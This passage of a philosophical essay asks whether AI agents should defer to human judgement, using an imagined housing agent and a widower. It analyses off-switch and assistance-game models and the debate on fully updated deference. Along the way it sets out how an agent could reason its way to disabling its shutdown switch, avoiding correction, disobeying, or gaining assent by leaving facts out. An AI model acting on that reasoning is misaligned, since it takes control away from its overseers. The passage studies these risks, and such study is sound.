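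Lange thinks the usual objections to replacement apply even more strongly to AI. A human expert may hesitate or contradict herself, which warns people that she could be wrong, but an AI system often gives no such sign. Its good record may lead people to assume it has considered whatever they know. And if it gives an answer without reasons, a doctor who gives up her own reasoning gets no other reasoning to replace it.

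Lange proposes that people defer by default to an AI system with a proven advantage, unless the question lies outside the domain in which the system was validated, there is evidence of bias or repeated errors, a comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees, or the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider. He accepts that few current systems meet the standard for default deference, although some medical imaging systems come close.

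Where none of these conditions holds, the user simply defers, which in practice looks much like replacement. The account also relies on people spotting what an opaque system has overlooked, which they may often be unable to do. Still, the condition about domains matters for flourishing. A hospital can validate a scan reader by checking which patients had tumours, but nobody has validated an AI system on whether a contented life without friends is a good one, so on Lange's account people have no default reason to defer to it on that question. Whether an AI that did know better would have its own reason to defer to people is a separate problem.

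### Can someone else tell you what is good?

Someone who takes a perfectly reliable adviser's word on a moral question might still not understand why the answer is right. In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), Alison Hills imagines Eleanor, who enjoys eating meat but has begun to wonder about it. She asks a trustworthy friend, who tells her it is wrong, and she believes it without thinking further. If the friend is right and reliable, Eleanor may know that eating meat is wrong, but Hills argues that she doesn't understand *why* it is wrong. Someone who understands can explain the reasons in her own words and work out what follows when the case changes, whereas Eleanor couldn't say whether the same reasons apply to oysters.

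Hills thinks this matters because a good person does the right thing for the reasons that make it right. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) surveys related worries, including that deferring to others stunts moral growth and is inauthentic. All these worries apply even when the adviser is right, so a more accurate AI would not resolve them.

Other philosophers have defended moral testimony. Paulina Sliwa argued in 2012 that people take moral advice all the time and nobody objects. A manager who worries that she is biased towards a friend may sensibly ask a colleague what would be fair. David Enoch argued in 2014 that if relying on one's own judgement makes one more likely to wrong somebody, one should defer for that person's sake. It would be self-indulgent to risk harming a patient in order to understand medical ethics for oneself. I find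 this persuasive when a mistake would harm other people. The argument is weaker when the widower is deciding how to spend his own evenings, because a mistake would mostly harm him, and making the decision himself may be part of what makes the life his.

Hills's opponents and supporters can agree that it is better to get an adviser's reasons along with the verdict. Landes and colleagues point out that a person who weighs those reasons and finds them good isn't deferring, and she can do this even if she distrusts the adviser.

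*Beyond Ethical Alignment* (Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues, 2025) describes proposals for artificial moral assistants, AI systems meant to help people with moral decisions, that differ in how much they leave to the user. At one end, the assistant makes the decision. Julian Savulescu and Hannah Maslen proposed that users supply their own principles and the assistant recommend the action that fits them best. That respects disagreement between users, but it could turn the assistant into an echo chamber, and the assistant still reaches the verdict for them. Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers's Socratic assistant would supply considerations and arguments and leave the conclusion to the user.

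A Socratic assistant has to reason well out loud. Galatolo and colleagues split this into two tasks, working out what a value such as loyalty requires in a particular situation and judging whether an action meets that requirement. The 18 open models they tested did worse on the first task. Gemma 3 12B, one of the best, reasoned acceptably in about 80% of cases when deriving a requirement and 98% when applying one. These exact figures are unreliable, because the automatic classifier that marked the answers matched the human judges only about 75% of the time. The models were also fairly small and are now old. But the first task is the one the widower would need help with, since he has to work out what friendship or loyalty requires in his position.

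People may not weigh the reasons an AI gives them, either. Landes and colleagues found that an AI's recommendation was no more persuasive with good reasons than with none, although absurd reasons may have made it less persuasive.

### Checking an answer that nobody can look up

*Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes MedEthEx, an early attempt to automate moral expertise. A medical ethicist trained the system by giving it the right response to a series of cases. It could not learn from two trainers who disagreed, because it needed one definitive response to each case. At best, it could approximate the ethicist who had trained it. Today's models learn from far more people, but their developers still have to decide what to do when those people disagree.

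Human experts have no answer key either. Appiah can't prove his advice is correct any more than GPT-4o can, so the lack of a key doesn't show that people are better judges, though it does limit how an AI system could earn trust.

Forecasts are the easiest claims to check. Before the widower moves, he and the housing agent could each record a prediction of how lonely he will say he is in six months. If the town did this for several hundred residents, and chose at random who moved first, it could learn whether the agent predicts better than the residents do. A good record would justify relying on the agent's forecasts, but it would not show how much loneliness a man should accept for a quiet life.

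We can also check whether an adviser is consistent without agreeing on the right answer, although a consistent adviser can still be wrong. *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment* treats giving the same advice on the same issue as a minimum requirement for an adviser. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* found that ChatGPT's advice on two famous dilemmas became more utilitarian from one version to the next. If the versions give opposite answers to the same dilemma, at least one is wrong or the dilemma has no single right answer. Either way, a software update shouldn't change what is good for the widower.

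Endorsement is the check that comes closest to flourishing itself. The widower could spend a winter at the chess club and then say whether his life was better for it. His answer would count as evidence on most theories of well-being, and it could show that the agent had been right when he was wrong. But an agent that arranges his evenings for a whole winter also helps to form the person who gives that answer, just as training from childhood would have led the monk to endorse the monastery. Mill's competent judges offer a partial remedy. The town could ask people who have lived both with and without friends, and who did not come to either life through the agent, though some of them would probably choose the quiet flat.

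## Would a better-informed AI still have reason to defer to people?

Suppose the housing agent predicts better than the widower whether a new flat would suit him. It recommends a move, and he refuses. If the agent's goal is to fill the town's flats well, his refusal is an obstacle and the agent has a reason to get round it. It also has a reason to stop anyone switching it off because, as the computer scientist Stuart Russell has pointed out, a machine can't achieve its goal once it is off. Russell and others at Berkeley therefore proposed giving machines a goal that they can't pursue well without learning from people.

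### The assistance game

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) described what researchers now often call an assistance game. A person and a machine receive the same payoff, which depends on what the person wants. Only the person knows what that is at the start. The machine assigns a probability to each possibility and learns more from what she does. It doesn't take on her wants as its own. For example, a robot that watches someone every morning should learn that she wants coffee without wanting coffee itself.

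Both players gain when the machine learns, so the person has a reason to teach it. In one example, she makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, and the machine then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.52 to her and a staple 0.48. If only her own items counted, she would make two paperclips, but the machine might then conclude that she strongly prefers them and make 90, worth 46.8. If she makes one of each, and the machine infers that she has little preference, it will make 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.04 on her own items and gains 3.2 on the machine's.

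The game assumes the person knows what she wants. That is more plausible for someone choosing office supplies than for the widower, who may not know whether he wants friends.

### Why an uncertain agent would ask

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applies this idea to shutdown. A robot is considering an action that has value U to a person, but it doesn't know U. It can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or tell her its plan and wait. If it waits, she can let it go ahead or switch it off.

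Without asking, the robot can expect the better of E[U], the average value of acting, and 0. A perfectly rational person would allow the action only when U is positive, so asking is worth E[max(U, 0)]. This is never less than the robot could get alone:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

If the robot asks first, the person stops the action exactly when it would do harm, whereas a robot acting alone has to accept the bad cases along with the good ones. Asking is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could either help or do harm.

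Suppose moving is worth +10 to the widower with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. If the agent moves him without asking, the expected value is 2. If it asks, and he always knows whether the move would be good for him, he accepts 60% of the time and the expected value is 6. Even if the agent is 95% sure that the move is good, asking has an expected value of 9.5, compared with 9 for moving him without asking.

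His refusal matters to the agent because it is evidence that the move would be bad for him. A lightning strike that switched the agent off would provide no such evidence, so the agent would have good reason to protect itself from lightning.

### When the person makes mistakes

People are not perfectly rational. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to nursery with no adult on board. Nobody would want that car to let the toddler turn it off.

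Let p be the probability that the move is good for the widower, and let e be the probability that he judges it wrongly, whichever case he is in. If the agent asks, he rightly accepts a good move with probability p(1 − e) and wrongly accepts a bad one with probability (1 − p)e. The two options are then worth

asking: 10p(1 − e) − 10(1 − p)e = 10p − 10e

acting: 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10.

When p is at least one half, so that acting is no worse than doing nothing, asking is better only if e is below 1 − p. At p = 0.6, the agent should ask if the widower is wrong less than 40% of the time. At p = 0.95, he must be wrong less than 5% of the time, and many of us would probably be wrong more often than that, given how poorly people forecast their own feelings. Since 1 − p is the agent's own chance of being wrong if it acts, an agent that defers only for the sake of accuracy should stop once it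 is less likely to be mistaken than he is.

In more recent theory, deference still depends on uncertainty. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) models a person who tells a robot her preferences and a robot that estimates their strength before deciding whether to act, do nothing or defer. If she is fully rational, the robot never disables its off switch. If her rationality is limited, the robot leaves the switch working only if it is uncertain about her preferences, and even then it may disable it.

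Designers can't solve this by making agents as uncertain as possible. An agent with little idea of what people want can't tell which plans are worth proposing, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the resulting loss is greater when the agent has more plans to choose from. They recommend that an agent's uncertainty match the evidence. But an agent designed this way has less reason to defer as its evidence improves.

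### When the agent misunderstands what people want

The calculation above takes the agent's 95% confidence at face value. An agent can also be confident because its designers left something out.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies robots that learn a person's preferences from a series of orders. A robot that always obeys can never do better than the person giving the orders. The paper proves that the best possible robot obeys every order only if the person is perfectly rational. Otherwise, it does better by sometimes disobeying, and as it learns, it comes to follow only the orders that were right anyway.

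However, this result assumes that the robot's model covers everything the person cares about. In simulations, Milli and colleagues found that robots whose models lacked some of those things disobeyed too often, and sometimes did worse than a robot that always obeyed. Adding irrelevant features to the models made robots more obedient, and they still did better than one that always obeyed.

An AI housing agent might record rent, warmth and distance from the shops, but nothing about neighbours. A widower might then refuse a flat that is cheaper, warmer and nearer the shops because he doesn't want to leave the people downstairs. No sensible weighting of the three recorded factors would explain his refusal, so the agent would treat it as a mistake.

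Milli and colleagues suggest a way to test whether a robot's model is missing something. The robot obeys for a trial period while checking whether its model can explain the orders. If it often can't, the model is probably incomplete, and the robot should go on obeying. In their simulations, a trial of ten orders improved results when features were missing from the model and did no long-run harm when they weren't. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that designers should err on the side of obedience in the meantime.

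Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows that a single programming error can completely remove a machine's reason to defer to a person. In his game, a machine chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability, depending on what the person wants. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has got a sign wrong, so that the machine counts the −50 as +54. A faulty machine prefers the risky action whatever it learns about the person, so her instruction to shut down doesn't change its choice. The −50 outcome therefore occurs in 5% of games, which contributes −2.5 to her average payoff across all games. Since she can gain at most 2 in any game, she can expect a loss however well she plays.

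Carey then wired the machine to shut down whenever the person told it to. The person could now expect a gain of 0.9 by ordering the safe action and then shutdown. But a faulty machine would avoid the situations in which the shutdown button worked, if it could. Rewarding the machine for shutting down didn't reliably help either. A large reward made a machine without faults shut down too, and a reward that exactly matched what the machine would lose failed if avoiding the button brought even a tiny benefit. Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on a small module that engineers can verify, so that it works even when the machine's beliefs about people are wrong.

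*Human Control* (2023) also shows that an assistance-game agent's willingness to shut down can depend on several conditions. Its proof that the agent will shut down when asked assumes, among other things, that the person never requests shutdown unnecessarily and that the agent knows what the person has observed. A housing agent could easily not know what the widower has heard about the new building.

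### Fully updated deference

Asking someone is also different from letting him decide. Suppose the agent is 95% sure the widower should move, and he is wrong 25% of the time. If he refuses, the agent's confidence should fall to about 86%, and on accuracy alone it should still move him. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a related problem with their game, in which the robot can learn what the person wants only from whether she presses the switch. A robot with other sources of information might do better by disabling the switch, learning what it needs to know and then deciding for itself.

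Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, developed this into an objection known as the problem of fully updated deference. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains it with an AI that considers it equally likely that people want red paperclips or yellow staples, and considers the wrong one worthless. If the AI guesses, it can expect half the possible value. Letting people switch it off and pursue their own aims would be better if they would achieve more than half. But the AI would do better still by staying on, finding out which they want, and making that. Its uncertainty therefore gives it a reason to learn from people, but not to let them stop it.

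This would be less worrying if the AI always learned the right answer, but Yudkowsky worries that its rule for learning what people want could be wrong. For example, an AI with a faulty rule might want to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. It would have a reason to ask them what the colour was, but not to let them object to the paperclips.

Russell replied that a rule for learning people's values is real progress, even if it isn't yet the right one. He pointed out that nobody can guess the square root of a trillion-digit number, but people can write an algorithm that finds it and prove the algorithm correct. Yudkowsky agreed that a good learning rule would probably be much simpler than a full description of human preferences. He still thought letting itself be shut down would never be the best choice for an AI with a bad rule.

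Russell also maintained that the AI would accept shutdown, for the reasons in the original off-switch argument. The AI would start with weak beliefs about what people want and become more certain only gradually. It could simply act on its best estimate only if it had nothing more to learn.

Much of the disagreement depends on whether the possibilities the AI starts with include what people really want. If they do, and the AI learns soundly, then even when fully informed it would resist shutdown only if shutdown would be worse for people by their own standards. If they don't, more evidence may only make the AI more confident of the wrong answer. Yudkowsky's objection is serious because people want an off switch partly in case they have built the AI wrongly. Russell may be right that an AI would take a long time to learn something as complicated as what makes a life good, but on this argument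 people keep control only while the AI still has something to learn from them.

### A cost for acting without assent

A doctor's duty to get consent doesn't end when she knows more than her patient. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) describe a doctor who is confident that her patient needs an anaesthetic to sleep. The law requires her to ask him, and she expects him to refuse. She has to accept his refusal even if she is sure he is wrong.

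We can represent such a duty by adding a cost, c, whenever the agent acts without the person's assent. Acting is now worth 20p − 10 − c, so asking beats it when

e < 1 − p + c/10.

With c = 2 and p = 0.95, the agent should overrule the widower only if he is wrong more than 25% of the time, rather than 5%. The value of c doesn't shrink as the agent learns more. But we can't use the model to determine whether c is justified or how large it should be, because that depends on why people should have authority over decisions they may get wrong.

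A fixed cost c protects people's say over small decisions better than over large ones. If the move were worth +1,000 or −1,000, the last term would be c/1,000, so setting c at 2 would raise the permitted error rate by only 0.2 percentage points. The agent might let the widower choose his curtains but overrule him about where he lives. Designers could make c grow with the stakes, or rank assent above any benefit, however large.

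*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats shutdown as a special case of the assistance game. Besides uncertainty, it argues for incomplete preferences, which leave some options unranked, and for non-Archimedean utilities, in which no amount of one good can make up for losing another. If people's assent had that kind of priority, no gain in other goods could make up for acting without it.

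Penalizing the agent for acting without assent also gives it a reason to obtain assent by any means that works. It might tell the widower about the new flat's heating and leave out the stairs. The formula doesn't account for this because it treats his error rate as fixed. In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues set out requirements for an agent that accepts correction, including that it let its programmers switch it off and that it not manipulate or deceive them.

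Unlimited deference would be dangerous too. Critch and Krueger imagine an AI system that runs a city's electrical grid and lets one person decide to shut it down. Many people who never agreed to the shutdown could suffer or die. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) therefore defines how we should want an agent to behave in particular circumstances. It also drops an earlier requirement that agents never cause people to shut them down, because an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe perhaps ought to encourage people to shut it down. Under this approach, the town could give the widower the last word about his own flat without letting him cut off the hospital's power.

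## What gives human judgement authority if it is not the most accurate?

With the term c, the last calculation gives the widower a say over his flat, but it doesn't show why he should have one. The reason can't be that he knows best if the housing agent is more likely to be right. Defenders of human authority have offered other reasons, all of which could apply to people who often judge badly.

### A life that its owner rejects

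The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued in *Sovereign Virtue* (2000) that nobody can improve a person's life by imposing on her something that she thinks worthless. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Living well means meeting the challenge of one's own life well, by acting on one's convictions about what is worth doing.
2. Someone who does a thing only because others force her to is not acting on her convictions.
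3. So the thing does not make her life better, even if it would have done so had she believed in it.

On this view, a man who prays only to avoid punishment gains nothing from praying, even if the devout life is the best one. Likewise, the housing agent could not improve the widower's life by forcing him into a chess club he thinks pointless. Dworkin did not object to seat-belt laws, because nearly everyone already wants to stay alive and the law helps them do it. He was concerned with people's convictions about what makes a life good, which often differ from what they feel like doing.

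Richard Arneson, in *Human Flourishing Versus Desire Satisfaction*, rejects Dworkin's requirement because people can be wrong about the value of their own lives. Suppose a doctor cures children for forty years and then, in a late depression, decides it was a waste. If her life can't benefit from anything she rejects, those years did nothing for her, which is hard to believe. The requirement also leaves unclear which opinion should count when someone changes her mind. Arneson thinks that mild pressure, such as taking away a few worthless options, can sometimes give a person a better life than she would have chosen.

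A defender of Dworkin can reply that the doctor believed in her work while she was doing it, so it was hers in a way that forced prayer never is. The source of the pressure may matter too. A friend who nags the widower to come out on Thursdays is part of his life, and he can tell her to stop. The same nagging would be more coercive from an agent that controls his lease.

Railton's demand that a person's good should not alienate him is easier to meet, because it requires only that the good engage him "at least if he were rational and aware". Fanciullo argues in *Alienation, Engagement, and Welfare* that hedonists, desire theorists and objective list theorists should all accept such a constraint. In *Alienation, Resonance, and Experience in Theories of Well-Being*, Alwood doubts that it can distinguish between the theories, because he thinks they must all allow that people are sometimes alienated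 from their own well-being. Railton's demand does not rule out the chess club for the widower if a better-informed version of him would enjoy it, whatever he says today.

Dworkin's requirement also has a gap. He accepted that a parent might make a child practise the piano if the child would later value it, provided that her approval was genuine and not produced by methods that weakened her ability to think it over. An agent that forecasts well could use the same reasoning to push the widower into the club in October because it expects him to be glad by March. The endorsement argument protects him from a life he would go on rejecting, but much less from being pushed.

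### Being right and being in charge

Whether the hospital should open all night is a different sort of question, because the town has to settle it for everybody. An old argument holds that such questions should go to the people who know the answers. *Estlund on Epistocracy* (2012) sets it out in four steps, which fit the town's agents without much change:

1. Political questions have true answers.
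2. Only a few know them.
3. If political questions have true answers, those who know them should rule.
4. So the few should rule.

The political philosopher David Estlund denies that knowing what a society ought to do is enough to give someone a right to rule. He calls the inference from knowledge to a right to rule the expert/boss fallacy, and his usual answer to it is "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He has granted, in an essay on expertise and the common good, that if some people have this knowledge, there is a strong reason to give them the power to act on it. Many democrats deny that political questions have true answers, or that only a few people know them, but Estlund thinks neither reply is decisive.

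Estlund (2009), in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, compares political experts with doctors. It makes sense to defer to a good doctor, but her right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. Most people have never consented to their government, so a government needs some other justification. Estlund's argument can be put like this:

1. To rule people who have not consented, one needs a justification that every qualified point of view could accept.
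2. Some qualified points of view could doubt that the supposed experts really know best.
3. So expertise alone does not justify anyone's rule.

A point of view is "qualified" if it isn't crazy, vicious or otherwise unfit to block a justification. A racist's objection to political equality doesn't count, but a point of view can be mistaken and still be qualified. In Estlund's example, even if the pope knows God's will, it doesn't follow that a state may coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine, because atheists can reasonably doubt that he knows it. Similarly, a resident's doubt that the agents understand what the town is for would count against putting them in charge, even if she were wrong.

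The economist Bryan Caplan disagreed with Estlund in a debate in Cato Unbound (2006). Estlund took him to favour giving people who know more economics a larger say. Caplan answered in a later post that "because I know best", if true, is a much better reason for ruling than "because there are more of us". He also pointed out that majorities boss people around as much as experts would. Estlund conceded this in *On Bosses*. He doesn't object to bosses as such, and thinks that "what makes you boss?" sometimes has a good answer.

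Estlund compares the authority of democracy to that of a jury. After a fair trial, a jailer has a duty to hold a convicted man even if he privately thinks the jury got it wrong. The verdict wouldn't bind anyone if the court had tossed a coin, so the trial's tendency to find the truth matters. But nobody has to show that a jury is the most accurate method. Estlund thinks democracy has authority because it does better than chance and is the most accurate procedure acceptable to all qualified points of view. Hardly anyone has agreed to its authority, but he argues that it would be wrong to refuse, and that people who wrongly refuse are as bound as if they had agreed.

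Thomas Mulligan, in *On the Compatibility of Epistocracy and Public Reason* (2015), objects that Estlund's test would rule out democracy too. If one reasonable doubter can block rule by experts, another can block rule by voters, and no government would pass. Estlund can reply that it is more reasonable to doubt that economists know best than to doubt that a fair vote does better than a coin toss. That seems right, but the reply depends heavily on the meaning of "qualified", which he deliberately does not fully define.

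Bet On It's *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet* reports a more awkward objection from Jason Brennan. He claims that ignorant and irrational people have no right to power over others, just as nobody should have to accept a verdict from jurors who slept through the trial. He does not claim that knowing more gives anyone a right to rule. If residents vote carelessly on the hospital, the patients have a complaint that Estlund's question does not answer. Estlund accepts part of this, since he thinks a democracy of selfish, uninformed voters would lose the accuracy its authority depends on. But a complaint against careless voters does not justify putting the agents in their place, because the agents would still need their own claim to authority.

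Who decides can also change which options are available. *Estlund on Epistocracy* notes that a second-best choice from a good set of options may beat an expert's best choice from a worse set. Residents might take in lodgers or volunteer as drivers for a plan their own council voted for, but refuse if an agent announced the same plan. The agent would then have fewer workable plans to choose from, even if it chose perfectly among them.

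Estlund's argument would weaken if the agents' record became so clear that no one with a qualified point of view could doubt it. Engineers are already close to that position on whether a bridge will stand, but it is hard to see what record could produce such agreement on whether the town should keep its old market.

### The kind master

Suppose the agents never do anything the residents would object to. Philip Pettit, the best-known modern defender of republican political theory, would still say that the residents might be unfree. In *Republicanism* (1997) he revived an old example, the slave whose master is kind. The master never beats him or gives him an unwelcome order, but he could start tomorrow, and nobody would stop him. Pettit's argument is short:

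1. A person is free only if nobody has unchecked power to interfere with her choices.
2. A kind master has that power even if he never uses it.
3. So a person with a kind master is not free.

Pettit calls such power domination. It doesn't depend on how accurate the powerful person's judgement is, because a master who always knew what was best for his slave would still have that power over him.

Critics such as Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer reply that the slave's freedom depends on how likely interference is. On their view, if there is one chance in a million that the housing agent will overrule the widower, he has lost very little freedom, and "unchecked power" is only another name for that small risk. Pettit answers that this would let people become free by flattering whoever controls them. A prisoner who charms his guard into unlocking the door has improved his chances of getting out, but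 he still needs the guard's permission. The widower would be in a similar position if he learned to phrase his requests in ways that made the agent more likely to approve them.

Another objection is that nobody could be free in Pettit's sense. Any large enough group of neighbours could gang up on the widower, so they have power over him even if they never think of using it. But Pettit asks only for laws and customs strong enough that people can look each other in the eye without fear or deference, not for perfect safety. This standard is vague, but a town can meet it more or less fully.

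On Pettit's view, an agent that gives great weight to the widower's assent is still a kind master if nobody outside it can enforce that weight, because its restraint depends on its own character. To end the domination, designers would need to give residents a check that does not depend on the agent's goodwill, such as a court that can reverse its decisions or a switch that the agent cannot override.

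Pettit applies the word "domination" only to agents with a will of their own, and some people will doubt that software has one. If it doesn't, the housing agent dominates nobody, but the company that controls it may.

### Standing and inheritance

Dean Ball, who works on AI policy at OpenAI, defends human authority while conceding almost every claim about what machines can do. His essay *The Silent Consensus*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional in November 2026, grew out of a Harvard lecture and gives his own views. The "silent consensus" is a belief he finds common in the technology industry, that people will inevitably hand the running of the world to machines. In the happy version, the machines are kind and people are like passengers in a very nice car. Ball rejects that future, although he admits that a convincing alternative is hard to describe.

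He also rejects the usual defence, which is that machines don't "really" understand anything. Unpopular Front's *Reason v. Rule*, for example, claims that AI can follow rules but cannot have Aristotle's practical wisdom. The scholar Leif Weatherby calls this style of argument "remainder humanism", as Wisdom of Crowds' *Remainder Humanism* explains, because it stakes human worth on whatever machines still do less well. Each new system can shrink the remainder. Ball's argument doesn't run that risk:

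1. A person's standing to direct her own life, and to share in governing, does not depend on being the wisest.
2. People made the civilisation that machines would take over, and each generation holds it in trust.
3. So the arrival of wiser machines does not end people's right to run it.

The first premise is very plausible. Ball observes that he doesn't lose his standing as a citizen because his neighbour has better judgement, and nobody proposes to take away a vote for that reason alone. Equal citizenship would explain why people should keep a say, but not why machines should be denied one or why people should have the larger share. Ball needs the second premise to explain those, and it is much more open to dispute.

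Ball himself raises the problem that machines have read nearly all of the human record and might be called its heirs. He agrees that in some sense they are. According to The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI*, he said in the lecture that even if AI systems join the conversation, it remains a human one. That is reasonable for poetry or law, which people made for people. It is less obvious that making something gives one's descendants a permanent right to direct it. The widower's neighbour, who arrived from abroad last year, has the same vote as families who have lived in the town for three centuries, and her vote doesn't depend on what her ancestors built there.

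The Harvard Salient agrees with Ball's conclusion but thinks he hasn't justified it. In its view, he values human activity merely for being human and doesn't explain what makes it worth preserving, such as the freedom to choose and the virtue to choose well. Ball could answer that people shouldn't have to prove their virtue to have a right to govern themselves, since foolish citizens can vote too. The criticism is stronger against the claim about stewardship, because people can look after an inheritance badly, and we can't tell whether they are doing so without some idea of what was good in it.

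### The better guide

In *The Problem of Authority*, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz asks what could ever justify one person in submitting to the will of another. His answer, known as the service conception, is that authorities exist to serve the people they direct. According to his "normal justification thesis", an authority is legitimate for someone if she would act better on the reasons she already has by following its directions than by trying to follow those reasons herself. A legitimate direction then replaces her own weighing of the reasons. Zagzebski modelled her preemptionism on this idea.

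Raz's test provides the most serious philosophical case for letting the agents rule. The nurse already has reasons to get home at a decent hour and to keep the ward staffed. If she would satisfy them better by following the rota agent than by haggling over swaps, the agent passes the test. Coordination strengthens the case, because a body that gets everybody to act on one workable plan gives them something that no individual's good judgement could. Drivers, for example, are better off obeying a traffic light than negotiating at every junction. If agents come to coordinate much better than councils, they will pass the test more often.

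However, Raz added a second test, the independence condition. *The Service Conception* limits authority to matters where it is better to conform to one's reasons than to decide for oneself without authority. The right dose of a heart drug is plainly such a matter, but whether to marry someone or live without friends plausibly isn't, so an agent could know best about those choices and still have no authority over the widower.

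How much Raz's theory protects depends on his exception, and he gave no list of what belongs in it. A hedonist might include almost nothing, while someone who thinks autonomy is a large part of a good life might include most of life. If an agent drew the line by its own estimate of what was better for the widower, it would be deciding how much he may decide for himself. On Raz's view there is a fact about where the line falls, and an agent could in principle find it more accurately than people can. His theory therefore protects certain decisions but doesn't guarantee that people have the final say on which ones.

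Raz's test is also harder to pass than it looks, because people must be able to use the authority. Daniel Viehoff (2016), in *Authority and Expertise*, argues that experts have authority only if they make up for some difficulty people have in acting on their own reasons. If reliably working out what the expert requires is no easier than assessing the reasons directly, people gain nothing by obeying. He adds that citizens who disagree deeply may have reason to follow different experts, or none, so no expert gains general authority over them all. The nurse can easily read an instruction from the rota agent, but if three agents offer the town three visions of a good old age, residents will need a view of old age to know which one to trust.

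*Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority* argues that the normal justification thesis is an inadequate test for *political* authority. Estlund's question gives one reason to think so. The thesis can explain why each nurse would do well to follow the rota, but a nurse who reasonably doubts the rota can still ask what gives anyone the right to impose it on her.

### Wrongs that people go on choosing

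If human judgement has authority even when it is wrong, that authority extends to some very bad decisions. A reliable adviser that deferred to lawmakers in 1800 would have helped them manage slavery. Estlund admits that many democratic laws are unjust and says they bind people only within limits. If an AI system can identify a present-day wrong more reliably than voters can, it might be reasonable to question where those limits are.

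One reply is that refusing to help is different from taking over. A clerk in 1800 could have resigned without claiming a right to govern, and an agent could likewise argue against an order or decline to carry it out. This works well for one agent among many. But if agents ran the hospital, the housing and the food supply, their joint refusal would amount to a veto, and they would in effect govern the residents. An adviser built in 1800 would probably also have missed the wrong, since it would have learned from the people who were committing it. The argument from moral error depends on machines escaping our mistakes, but they may preserve them with more confidence.

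The victims of a wrong may also have no say in the first place. *Persuasion*'s *Yes, Human Beings Are Exceptional* argues that humans have special moral importance, yet it calls factory farming, which makes billions of animals suffer each year, an atrocity. Critics of "speciesism" compare the preference for humans to racism. The article replies that racism is wrong because it invents a moral difference where none exists, so the question is whether the qualities that make us human matter morally.

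A being's interests can count even if it has no authority to decide. Parents decide for a baby whose interests count as much as theirs, and people could hold authority over the land while owing a great deal to the animals on it. Laukkonen and colleagues say AI should support ecological flourishing as well as human flourishing. But none of the arguments for human authority requires people to be good trustees. Pigs can't vote or take part in public justification, and if we applied Pettit's test to them, we would plainly be their masters.

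Nobody knows whether AI systems will ever have a welfare of their own. If they did, Pettit's argument would count against human authority, because people who could rewrite or delete an agent at will would be its masters, however kind they were. Trusteeship is a less satisfying answer in this case, because parents give up their authority as a child becomes able to speak for herself. Ball's argument from inheritance is the most exposed to this worry, because it would rule out a similar handover more or less permanently.

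### What people would want if they knew more

Eliezer Yudkowsky tried to keep human authority without making human mistakes permanent. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), he proposed that a very powerful AI should carry out what humanity would want if people "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". In his first example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who knows this and wants to help Fred will give him box B.

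The AI would forecast how humanity's wishes would develop as people learned more and grew up further together. It would act where the forecast wishes agreed and hold back where they conflicted. Yudkowsky wanted the procedure to allow for moral growth, so that an AI built in a cruel age would not enforce that age's values for ever. He also wanted it to leave humankind in charge of its own destiny. Animals and AI systems would have no votes, but they would benefit if wiser people would care about them.

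Such a forecast is still more or less Fred's own judgement, because he would ask for box B as soon as he learned where the diamond is. Yudkowsky used "distance" to mean how far an extrapolated wish is from anything the present person would recognise. As that distance grows, Fred's case becomes a poorer guide. If the AI said that the widower, after three centuries of reflection, would want the town to abolish private homes, he could fairly reply that this was someone else's opinion.

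There may also be no single answer for the AI to forecast. The philosopher Richard Brandt defined a person's good by what he would want after "cognitive psychotherapy", which meant confronting the relevant facts repeatedly and vividly. Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, discusses a Harvard professor who is considering a job in Los Angeles and asks whether he would prefer it after such treatment. Velleman objects that different vivid presentations of the same facts may move a person differently. A film of the Los Angeles traffic and a table of commuting times could carry the same information but leave the professor with different desires. Whoever picks the presentation then has some influence over what he "would" want. An AI making the forecast would have to pick a presentation too, as well as the order in which it imagined him learning the facts.

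Even a perfect forecast of people's judgement is only evidence of what they would decide, and it lacks the authority of their actual decision. A polling company's prediction would not elect anybody, even if the company could predict elections without error, and a flawless forecast of a jury's verdict would not entitle a jailer to lock up the defendant. Estlund's argument explains why, since the procedure binds people and they could reasonably doubt the forecaster.

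Doctors already treat such forecasts this way. When a patient is unconscious, they may ask her family what she would have wanted and act on the answer, but they ask her directly if she is awake. An AI's forecast could reasonably guide decisions for people who can't answer, and would be a good way to start a conversation with those who can. The agent could tell the widower, "I think you would want this if you had seen the following", and show him, so that the judgement is his if he agrees.

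### What people can give away by consent

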